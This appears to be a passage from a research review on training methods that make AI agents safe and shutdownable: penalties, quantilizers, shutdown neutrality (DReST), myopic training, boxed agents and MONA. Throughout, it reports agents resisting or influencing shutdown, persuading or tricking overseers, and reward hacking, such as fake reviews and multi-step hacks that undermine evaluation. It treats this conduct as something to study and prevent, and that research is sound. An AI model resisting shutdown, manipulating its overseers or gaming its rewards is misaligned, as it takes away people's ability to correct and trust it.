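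*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty during training. The agent earns reward for completing a task, and fixed rules deduct reward at the step where it does something forbidden, such as deleting files or repeating a request that someone has just refused. The agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail without breaking a rule, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. But if one of them also wiped a database and lost 1 point, the average is −0.25. That attempt is 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it, so the agent can learn from the group even though every attempt failed.

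Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents type real commands into a computer. Across five training runs of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. The agent also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so the drop in violations did not come from the agent doing less.

The effect on performance is much less clear. The penalized agent succeeded on 9.7% of tasks and the unpenalized one on 12.2%, with a spread between runs of six to eight percentage points. Li and Shi describe these rates as equal and near the floor. With so few successes, even a one-third drop would be hard to detect. The stronger evidence that the penalty does little harm to performance comes from simpler simulated jobs in system administration and customer service, where agents kept a high success rate with almost no violations. However,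 agents could follow the rules in those jobs and still finish the work. A rule against gathering resources would reduce performance more in any job where resources help.

An agent trained by this method can learn to do nothing, as a SafeLife agent can when its penalty is too strong. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run. They recommend penalizing specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. They also give the agent credit for the correct alternative, such as checking a customer's identity before acting, and start training with a few demonstrations of it.

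### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) limit how hard an agent optimizes. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a competent human shopkeeper might take and the probability of each. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

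A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.1 and the shopkeeper makes a ruinous decision once in 10,000, the quantilizer makes one at most once in 1,000. An agent that maximizes its score has no such limit, and will take a ruinous action every time if that action has the highest score.

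The quantilizer can perform almost as well as a perfect maximizer, but it can hardly use ideas that the shopkeeper would almost never have. If the shopkeeper's possible decisions are spread evenly between $0 and $100 in value, the shopkeeper averages $50, the quantilizer averages $95 and a perfect maximizer gets $100. But if the shopkeeper has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a brilliant plan, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of choosing it.

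Long tasks are a bigger problem. Suppose a fraud needs one particular step on each of three days, and the shopkeeper has a 1% chance of taking each step. He would commit the fraud one time in a million. An agent that picks from the best tenth of actions each day could take each step 10% of the time and commit the fraud one time in a thousand, a thousand times as often as the shopkeeper. To restore the tenfold limit, the agent has to rank whole three-day plans and pick from the best tenth of those.

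A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of its options, earns much less when it chooses a month-long plan than when it chooses each day's action. Suppose daily profits are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10. Picking from the best tenth every day adds about $526 over thirty days. Picking from the best tenth of month-long plans adds only about $96, because few plans have high profits on most days. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that quantilizers add enough safety to justify the lost performance.

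### Removing the incentive to resist shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed four conditions for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. Thorstad (2026) lists them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

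Utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong that Soares and colleagues examined, is meant to meet the first condition. The designer adds a correction to the agent's goal so that the agent always values being shut down exactly as much as continuing. If the shop agent expects to earn 80 by continuing and 0 if the owner switches it off, it gets a bonus of 80 for being switched off, so it has nothing to gain by stopping her.

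However, the agent then behaves as if shutdown were impossible. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an agent has no incentive to preserve its own ability to shut down safely. If the off switch breaks, it has no reason to spend anything on a repair. It can also plan badly. In the Monday choice, the agent can either clear the last mugs for $60 or spend $20 on stock that brings in $100 over the next two days. If there is a 50% chance that the owner will close the shop on Monday night, restocking is worth $30 on average and the clearance $60. The indifferent agent ignores the possible closure and restocks, which costs the owner $30 on average.

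The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown. The agent is uncertain about what its owner wants and treats her reaching for the switch as evidence of what she wants. Suppose it is considering a new product line that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the agent does its job better when it leaves the switch alone.

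Whether the agent should defer to its owner depends on how often she is right. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring to her is worth 6 − 10e, so the agent should defer only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the agent becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, it should defer only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. An agent that is confident for bad reasons will therefore stop deferring when the owner most needs it to defer. Thornley and colleagues object that the agent must also have the goal of giving the owner what she wants, which seems to require solving the problem that shutdown was supposed to protect against.

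Several other proposals have possible faults. An agent whose goal is to be shut down might misbehave on purpose so that people shut it down. A timer, which makes the agent prefer to stop after a set period, may have no setting that is long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until shutdown. Such an agent still has preferences between trajectories of the same length. Given two ten-day runs of the shop, it picks the one that sells more mugs. But it chooses at random between a ten-day run and a twenty-day run, even if the twenty-day run sells far more. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

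No ordinary scoring of outcomes produces this behaviour. The agent would have to give a ten-day run with 50 sales and a ten-day run with 40 sales the same score as a twenty-day run with 200. The two ten-day runs would then have equal scores, but the agent prefers 50 sales to 40. Its preferences are therefore incomplete. This matters because theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley, which show that agents often have reasons to prevent or cause their own shutdown, assume complete preferences.

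To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues have it play the same small game many times in a row. Their reward, called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the length it has chosen now, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most coin value it could have collected in a trajectory of that length. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast repetition becomes unprofitable. With λ at 0.9 and two possible lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long version ten times running. In round 11, another long trajectory multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, while a short one multiplies it by 1.69. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't simply take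 turns. Its best policy is to choose a length at random with equal odds and then collect as many coins as it can.

The agent plays on a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The game ends after four steps unless the agent walks over a button that adds four more. The agent can reach the coin worth 2 in four steps, and the coin worth 3 with the extra time.

Thornley and colleagues use two measures. Usefulness is the expected fraction of coin value the agent collects, out of the total available in a trajectory of the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses each half the time and 0 when it always chooses the same one. After about 131,000 rounds of training, ordinary agents scored 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality. DReST agents scored 0.90 for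 usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality, and learned to collect coins about as quickly. Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" was small.

Designers of a real agent won't know m, the best possible result for each length. To test how much this matters, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. At 0.5, the agent still chooses its less favoured length about 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough.

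### What a neutral agent gives up

The usefulness score does not capture all of the lost performance. In the game above, an ideal ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 3. An ideal neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 2.5, which is 17% less, yet both get a perfect usefulness score of 1. Thorstad makes this objection with a similar game, where the loss can be as large as one likes. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. He considers this a serious loss, since a longer run is often better simply because it leaves more time to do good work.

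Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because scoring by total coins would reward a preference for longer trajectories. They also don't expect a deployed agent to flip a coin over whether to resist shutdown, since it can only make an early or late shutdown more or less likely. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral in a stronger sense: roughly, it won't give anything up to shift probability between different trajectory lengths. Similarly, someone who is happy to decide by flipping a coin has no reason to pay to have the coin weighted. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some resources, if only time and effort, so a neutral agent wouldn't do it.

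This changes how the agent loses performance but doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of a short run worth 4 points and a 50% chance of a long run worth 10, for an average of 7. It can give up 1 point to raise the chance of the long run to 80%. The runs are then worth 3 and 9, and the average rises to 7.8. An agent that maximizes its average score makes this trade. A neutral agent doesn't, because it would score 1 point less whichever run it got, so it misses out on 0.8 points on average. Similarly, a neutral shop agent wouldn't pay a $5 bill to keep its own server running, even if another month of trading would bring in $1,000. Somebody else has to pay the bill, or the designer has to reward the agent for paying it when told to.

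Earlier experiments used only a handful of grids, but in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks on grids they had never seen. With PPO, DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness on the new grids, compared with 0.67 for ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. A second training algorithm gave a similar result. The researchers suggest that choosing game lengths at random keeps the agents from memorizing their training grids. As in SafeLife, the restriction may have helped because the learner was imperfect. However, neutrality reached only about 0.75, and the usefulness score still doesn't count what the agents lost by choosing shorter games.

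They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 prompts in which it could earn a higher expected reward by influencing its human overseer so as to avoid shutdown. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST training.

An expanded version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports the newest tests, which used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. Training reduced the probability Qwen put on the long trajectories from 99.5% to 48.7%, and afterwards both models almost never chose a bad trajectory. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts of a new kind, where influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible trajectory length,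 as in the example with 7 and 7.8 points.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% |

Influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely answer on 59% of these prompts before training and on 0.6% afterwards. For Llama, the share fell from 53% to zero. These effects are large given that the models were trained on a different kind of prompt. But a fully neutral agent would never sacrifice score to influence shutdown, and the chance of doing so was still 23% or 30%. Llama also learned a cruder rule than the researchers intended, avoiding influencing shutdown even when doing so would not have lowered its score or would have improved it at every length. This reduces performance further, and the theory doesn't require it. All of these tests were multiple choice, and nobody has yet measured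 how much work a neutral agent gets done over a long job when the score includes the value of continuing.

### When the cost is worth paying

Thorstad suspects that the loss in performance may be unnecessary. An agent may generally prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked, as his dog will drop something disgusting on command although it would rather eat it. A request to shut down also gives the agent a reason to think that carrying on would be harmful. For current models, a clear instruction often works, and adding a sentence to a prompt has almost no effect on performance. In the shutdown test with maths problems, the three most capable of thirteen models kept going between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4.

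But an instruction protects people only if the agent follows it. Thornley intends neutrality as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and such agents may not do what people want. The backstop helps only if neutrality is easier to train than good goals. Thornley and colleagues think it is, because a trajectory's length is easy to observe and the rule is simple, but they have not yet tested this.

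Neutral agents may also build other agents, and one of the researchers concedes in a reply to a reader about *Towards shutdownable agents* that POST alone doesn't prevent this. If building a helper looks worthwhile for every possible trajectory length, a neutral agent will build one. The easiest helper to build is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, while a capable helper that resists shutdown would need its own training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions and avoid an earlier shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing and stepping in.

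## What does an agent lose when it is trained only on short-term reward?

Myopic training reinforces each action only by the reward that follows almost at once, in the extreme case on the same step. This removes the reward for planning ahead, whereas impact penalties and neutrality about shutdown leave an agent with reasons to plan but make some plans unattractive. Under myopic training, later benefits don't affect what the agent learns. This applies to the benefits of having more money or control but, unfortunately, also to the later benefits of honest work.

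### Short horizons and short episodes

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces each action using the return, which is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The optimisation horizon is the number of rewards in that sum that training keeps. A horizon of one step keeps only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. The state of the world still carries over between steps, so the shop agent still has on Tuesday whatever stock it bought on Monday, but Tuesday's takings never reinforce what it did on Monday.

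Ordinary training is also short-sighted, but only about later episodes. If an episode lasts thirty days, the takings on day 31 don't reinforce any of the agent's choices during it. Given a choice between the clearance and restocking, the agent would restock on day 10. On day 30 it would clear the mugs, because new stock would bring in nothing before the episode ends.

An agent that ignores reward from later episodes loses little performance if the episode is long enough for the job, since this mostly affects decisions near the end, while a short horizon within the episode can affect every decision. But a horizon that covers the whole episode offers less protection, because an agent can do a lot of damage in thirty days.

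The length of a step also matters. For a language model, a step could be one word, one command or a whole report. If a step is a whole program, then rewarding the model separately for each finished program is one-step training, even though the model writes thousands of words to earn each reward. An agent can still learn to plan within a long step.

### Why later resources stop mattering

A cash reserve is useful because the agent can spend it later. A one-step learner compares only immediate rewards, so it gains nothing from a reserve that it can't use until tomorrow. It also gains nothing by preventing a shutdown tomorrow, though it might still lose today's reward if it is shut down this afternoon.

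A theorem in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) describes how many policies can be optimal when an agent's states, actions and rewards are fixed but its actions can have any effects. If the discount factor γ is 0 and each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal. If some states offer higher rewards than others and γ is close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A state's power depends on where the agent can go from there, so it can't influence an agent with γ = 0, whose best policy is the same wherever its actions lead.

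This protection disappears if the immediate reward depends on how many resources the agent holds. An agent rewarded each evening for a shop's takings that day has no reason to hoard cash, but one rewarded for the shop's bank balance does, however short its horizon.

### How large the loss can be

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives 0 now and 10 two steps later. With a discount factor of γ, the delayed reward is worth 10γ² now, so the second action is worth more only if γ is above 1/√10, or about 0.32. A one-step learner, with γ at 0, takes the 1 and forgoes the 10. The threshold rises with the delay, to about 0.93 if the 10 arrives after thirty steps and about 0.98 if it arrives after a hundred.

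Jiang and colleagues also give a worst-case bound. The designer judges the agent with one discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent plans with a smaller one, γ. If it knows exactly how the world works and every reward lies between 0 and R_max, it loses at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max

For γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound on lost return is 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 90. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent could lose up to 90 out of 100. A one-step learner (γ = 0) could lose up to 99.

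The weights on all present and future rewards add up to 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 10 at 0.9, so an agent trained at 0.9 leaves out a weight of 90.

Losses nearly this large can occur, for example if the mug shop is in a condemned building. The agent can stay and earn 1 a day for seven days and then nothing, or close the shop for seven days to move and then earn 1 a day forever. With γ at 0.9, staying is worth 5.2 and moving 4.8, so the agent stays. With the designer's γ of 0.99, staying is worth 6.8 and moving 93.2, so planning with the smaller γ loses the agent about 86.

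Most short-sighted choices are easier to recover from than failing to leave a condemned building in time. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a problem that limit how much an agent loses by planning only a few steps ahead, even when its model of the world is accurate. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards. Some of these features concern only the rewards, and others only how actions change the state. Intuitively, a short-sighted choice does little harm if the agent can soon undo it. For example, an agent that fails to restock on Monday can restock on Tuesday.

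### When a shorter horizon improves performance

Real agents have to estimate how the world works from limited data, so a shorter horizon can improve their results. In a long plan, each uncertain prediction depends on earlier ones. An agent that searches through many long plans will probably find one that looks excellent only because of chance patterns in its data, a mistake known as overfitting.

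The full bound in the 2015 paper has a second term for this error, which contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The term also grows with the number of policies that could be optimal and shrinks as the agent gets more data. The best discount factor is usually an intermediate one, because the agent performs worse if it ignores the future or relies too much on its predictions.

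Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each, judging results with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent saw between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour, used them to estimate a model, and planned with it. The best discount factor for planning averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, rising with the amount of data. A medium planning depth also earned the most reward in RockSample, a larger benchmark where the agent plans by simulating possible futures. The best depth grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

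These results support shortening the horizon of a poorly informed planner, but they don't show that an agent can be trained on one-step reward without hurting performance. Even with very little data, the best discount factor was well above 0 on average. Because the benefit of a shorter horizon comes from the agent's ignorance, it should shrink as agents learn more about the world. With plenty of data, a discount factor of 0.3 did worse than larger ones. The effects of a bad choice would also soon fade in these random problems, because each action could lead to any of five of the ten states.

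### The effective horizon

Many standard test environments require less foresight than the length of their episodes suggests. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 of them in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. The environments came from Atari games and two other collections, and their episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. None of the environments involve chance, and the researchers mapped every state, so they could calculate the best policy exactly.

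For each environment, the study checked whether the action with the best average result, if the agent acts randomly for the rest of the episode, is also the action a perfect player would choose. The study also ran PPO, the algorithm used in SafeLife, for five million steps.

| Is the best action before random play always optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 environments | 24 |
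| No | 15 | 36 |

The answer was yes in 104 of the 155 environments, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved.

The effective horizon generalizes this idea. Imagine an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, then plays randomly to the end m times after each sequence and averages the results. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

H = k + log_A(m)

that lets the algorithm find the best policy at least half the time, where A is the number of actions. With three actions, looking one step ahead and playing 81 random games gives 1 + 4 = 5. The amount of experience needed grows exponentially with H rather than with the length of the episode. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2. PPO solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula for a 50-step task gives about 10²⁵.

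An agent may need to consider distant rewards even when the effective horizon is short, because the random games count every reward until the end of the episode. Suppose a quiz has ten yes-or-no questions, and the player learns the total score only at the end. A player who guesses every later answer can expect 5.5 points after getting the first question right and 4.5 after getting it wrong. Random play is enough to reveal the right answer, so the effective horizon is short. But an agent trained only on the immediate reward receives nothing for its first nine answers, so it can learn only the tenth.

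The effective planning window, an older measure than the effective horizon, is a better guide to how much performance an agent loses through myopic training. It is how many steps ahead the agent must count rewards to choose well. In the quiz, the window is ten steps if the score comes at the end and one step if the player gets a point straight after each correct answer. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the effective horizon because it is much better at predicting how ordinary algorithms perform. However, those algorithms can learn from delayed rewards, unlike a one-step learner.

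Designers can sometimes make rewards arrive sooner. In potential-based shaping, they assign a value to each state and reward the agent immediately for moving to a more valuable one. If the owner of the mug shop counts the $100 that new stock will bring in as part of Monday's reward, restocking earns a reward of 80 on Monday and the clearance earns 60, so even a one-step learner restocks. But the owner must know in advance what the stock is worth or have another way to judge the purchase, such as an overseer's approval.

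### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that plans ahead within an episode but not beyond it. The paper presents BoMAI as a generally intelligent agent that doesn't seek power in the outside world, and therefore as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

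The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The episode also has a time limit. The agent chooses actions to maximize its total reward for the current episode, so it can use an early step to ask for information that it will need later in the episode.

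The sealed room would not be enough by itself. An agent that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to leave and start a project on its behalf, such as a program that takes control of the reward system. Caring only about the current episode would not be enough either, because an agent with internet access might seize control of its rewards within an afternoon. With both restrictions, the agent can affect the outside world only after it has received its last reward of the episode, so it gains nothing from power outside the room. It can still gain from influence inside the room, for example by talking the operator into staying until the time limit.

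This argument has a gap, because the agent has to learn how its rewards work. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting someone to alter the memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all of the agent's experience just as well as the correct one.

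Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Keeping track of the outside world during the episode should take extra memory, so the agent should come to prefer models in which outside events can't affect its current rewards.

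They prove two main results. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would. And as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent uses only "benign" models, meaning models in which its rewards don't depend on what its actions cause outside the room. The proofs need these assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability, however small, to the correct model of the world and to the mentor's actual policy.
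- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the correct model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The most doubtful assumption is that every dangerous model of the world needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, the researchers looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents tended to use larger neural networks in larger environments. This is far from showing that the assumption holds for every dangerous model.

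As specified, the algorithm could never run, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The agent also needs a human mentor to choose its actions in some episodes, though less and less often. The proposed room is a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy the whole apparatus if air leaks into the vacuum. The researchers think a nation or a large company could afford it.

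Even a practical version could only do work that fits inside a single conversation. It could advise the owner of the mug shop but not run the shop, since it can't email a supplier and respond to the answer within the same conversation. It resembles an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, in this respect. It can learn from earlier conversations, but it won't give up any reward in the current one to make the next more productive.

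Its answers may also be persuasive rather than correct, because the operator rewards answers that look right. The researchers don't consider this dangerous, since people can discover the error and try again. They suggest using later episodes to ask the agent for the best argument against its own proposal. But the agent can still cause harm without aiming to affect the outside world. If it recommends a plausible but useless cancer treatment and the operator believes it, patients will suffer.

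The safety result also applies only in the limit, after an unknown number of episodes. The researchers argue informally that the agent would be safe much earlier, because it should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it.

### Long tasks and long-horizon training

Training AI agents only on short-term reward could hurt their performance more as people give them longer jobs. A November report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR measures how long a task a model can handle, which it calls the model's "time horizon". It times human experts on each task, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the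 task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). For GPT-5, a model from 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long it takes the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The time horizon is also different from the optimisation horizon, which is a setting used in training. For example, a long programming job might take an agent 300 commands. Its developer could have trained it with one reward for the whole job, one for every ten commands, or one for each command on its own, and you can't tell which from the agent's time horizon.

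Some long jobs need little foresight because people can divide them up. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. Even then, a developer can reward some steps immediately, such as a repair that makes one more test pass. An early decision about how to organize the program is harder to reward, because it may look reasonable for days and then turn out to make the last feature impossible.

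Everyday work may contain more of these slow decisions than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months require collaboration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

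Myopic training probably sacrifices more performance in programming, where a computer can check the finished product, than in work where success is hard to judge. The loss depends on what the alternative can achieve, and ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward at the end. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If nobody can supply a good long-term reward for such work, a developer gives up less by training without one.

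Recent research on language-model agents mostly bases rewards on the final outcome. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent thinks and uses tools over many turns and receives a single reward of 1 or 0 for the whole sequence. The basic method compares several attempts at the same job, as RLVP does. If one attempt at a 50-turn job succeeds and the others fail, training reinforces all 50 of its turns, including any that were useless or harmful. With one-step training, the same reward would reinforce only the last turn.

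Working out which turns deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls infrequent rewards a fundamental bottleneck. Long-horizon training therefore also takes a lot of compute, because the trainer has to run the whole job to get one reward, which gives little information about any particular decision.

*One Act, Many Masks* (2026) describes two ways researchers are trying to solve this problem. One is to reward or check intermediate steps. The other is to extract more detailed credit from complete attempts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, mixing credit for the whole attempt with comparisons between individual steps. The balance between the two depends on how improbable the model's response was at each step. On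 simulated household chores and online shopping, this method had the highest average success rates of those compared.

Step-level credit of this kind is not myopic, because it still comes from the eventual outcome. Rewards for intermediate steps can be myopic, depending on how the trainer uses them. If the score for turn 5 reinforces only turn 5, the agent has a one-step horizon. But if the trainer reinforces every turn with the sum of the scores, an action in turn 1 can be reinforced for raising turn 5's score, so training can again reward a scheme that takes several turns.

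The popularity of outcome rewards suggests that developers find them useful for long tasks, but it doesn't show that long tasks require them. A controlled test would train the same model on the same jobs, with the same scores for each step, and change only how many earlier steps each score can affect. A language model has also already learned a great deal from text about how people debug programs and plan projects, so it may choose sensible early steps that its later training never rewarded. This is one reason to doubt that short-sighted training always produces a short-sighted agent. Another approach is to start with easier parts of a job. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) builds on curriculum learning, in which skills from simpler subproblems help the agent learn harder ones.

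A developer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole job. This helps only if honest investments pay off sooner than harmful schemes, and in the mug shop they don't. Restocking earns −$20 over one day, $30 over two, and $80 over three, so the agent needs a three-day horizon to prefer it to the $60 clearance. But the fake-review scheme that the agent sets up on Monday starts to make money on Tuesday, so any horizon long enough for the agent to learn to restock is also long enough for it to learn the scheme.

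## Can an overseer's approval replace the agent's own foresight?

An overseer's approval can reward a sensible investment before it pays off, so the mug shop's agent can learn to restock even with a horizon of one step. The agent gets no such reward for starting the fake-review scheme unless the first step also looks good to the owner. The shop therefore relies on the owner's foresight instead of the agent's.

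### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed this kind of supervision in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes his idea with an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The agent, Arthur, takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate highest, but these won't always get the best results. In chess, for example, an ideal player also finds strong moves whose point Hugh can't see.

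Christiano thought that judging outcomes directly would be too hard for an overseer, who would need, at least in principle, to be able to evaluate the entire future. If the overseer only rates actions, developers can start with a simple agent and overseer and make both more capable together.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training reinforces each action only by the reward for that step, but the reward includes the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent learns to choose the action a in state s with the highest value of

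r_MONA(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. When the shop agent restocks on Monday, rᴵ is −20 and rᴬ is the $100 that the owner expects the stock to bring in. In ordinary reinforcement learning the 100 would come from the takings on Tuesday and Wednesday. In MONA it comes from her forecast, and it is still 100 if the mugs don't sell.

As with any one-step training, Tuesday's reward can't reinforce Monday's part of the fake-review scheme. But if the owner likes the idea of star ratings anyway and doesn't check them, writing fake reviews on Tuesday earns high reward on its own. This is single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. The method targets multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, partly because an agent that acts over several steps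 can use the early ones to undermine the evaluation of the later ones.

They also prove a theorem about the agent's incentives, using a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the agent's action, the states of the world and the rewards as points, with arrows from each point to the points it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. This is true whenever the arrows form a path from the action, through that thing, to a reward used to train the action.

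In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from Monday's action to the state of the shop, then to its state on Tuesday and Wednesday, and from each day's state to that day's reward. The agent's objective includes all of these rewards, so it has an incentive to control all of these states and rewards. In the diagram for MONA, Monday's state still affects Tuesday's, but the objective includes only Monday's reward and approval, and no arrow leads back to them from Tuesday. The theorem is that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

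The proof is only a few lines long, and the result is only as good as the diagram. If the owner waits until Wednesday to decide how much she approves of Monday's action, there is an arrow from later states to the approval, and the theorem no longer applies. The agent also keeps an incentive to mislead her on the spot, for instance by describing a bad purchase as a bargain. Nor does the theorem guarantee good behaviour. An agent can take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step happens to look good, and a language model may bring habits from earlier training. (Whether myopic training leaves an agent unable or unwilling to plan ahead is a separate question.)

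Two further theorems concern MONA's performance. The first shows that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval always equals the value of the best possible continuation, which requires an overseer who already knows that value. The second shows that if the approval equals the reward an expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action for the expert to continue from. A MONA agent can therefore outperform the person it learns from, which a perfect imitator can't.

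### Writing tests, judging loans and blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps.

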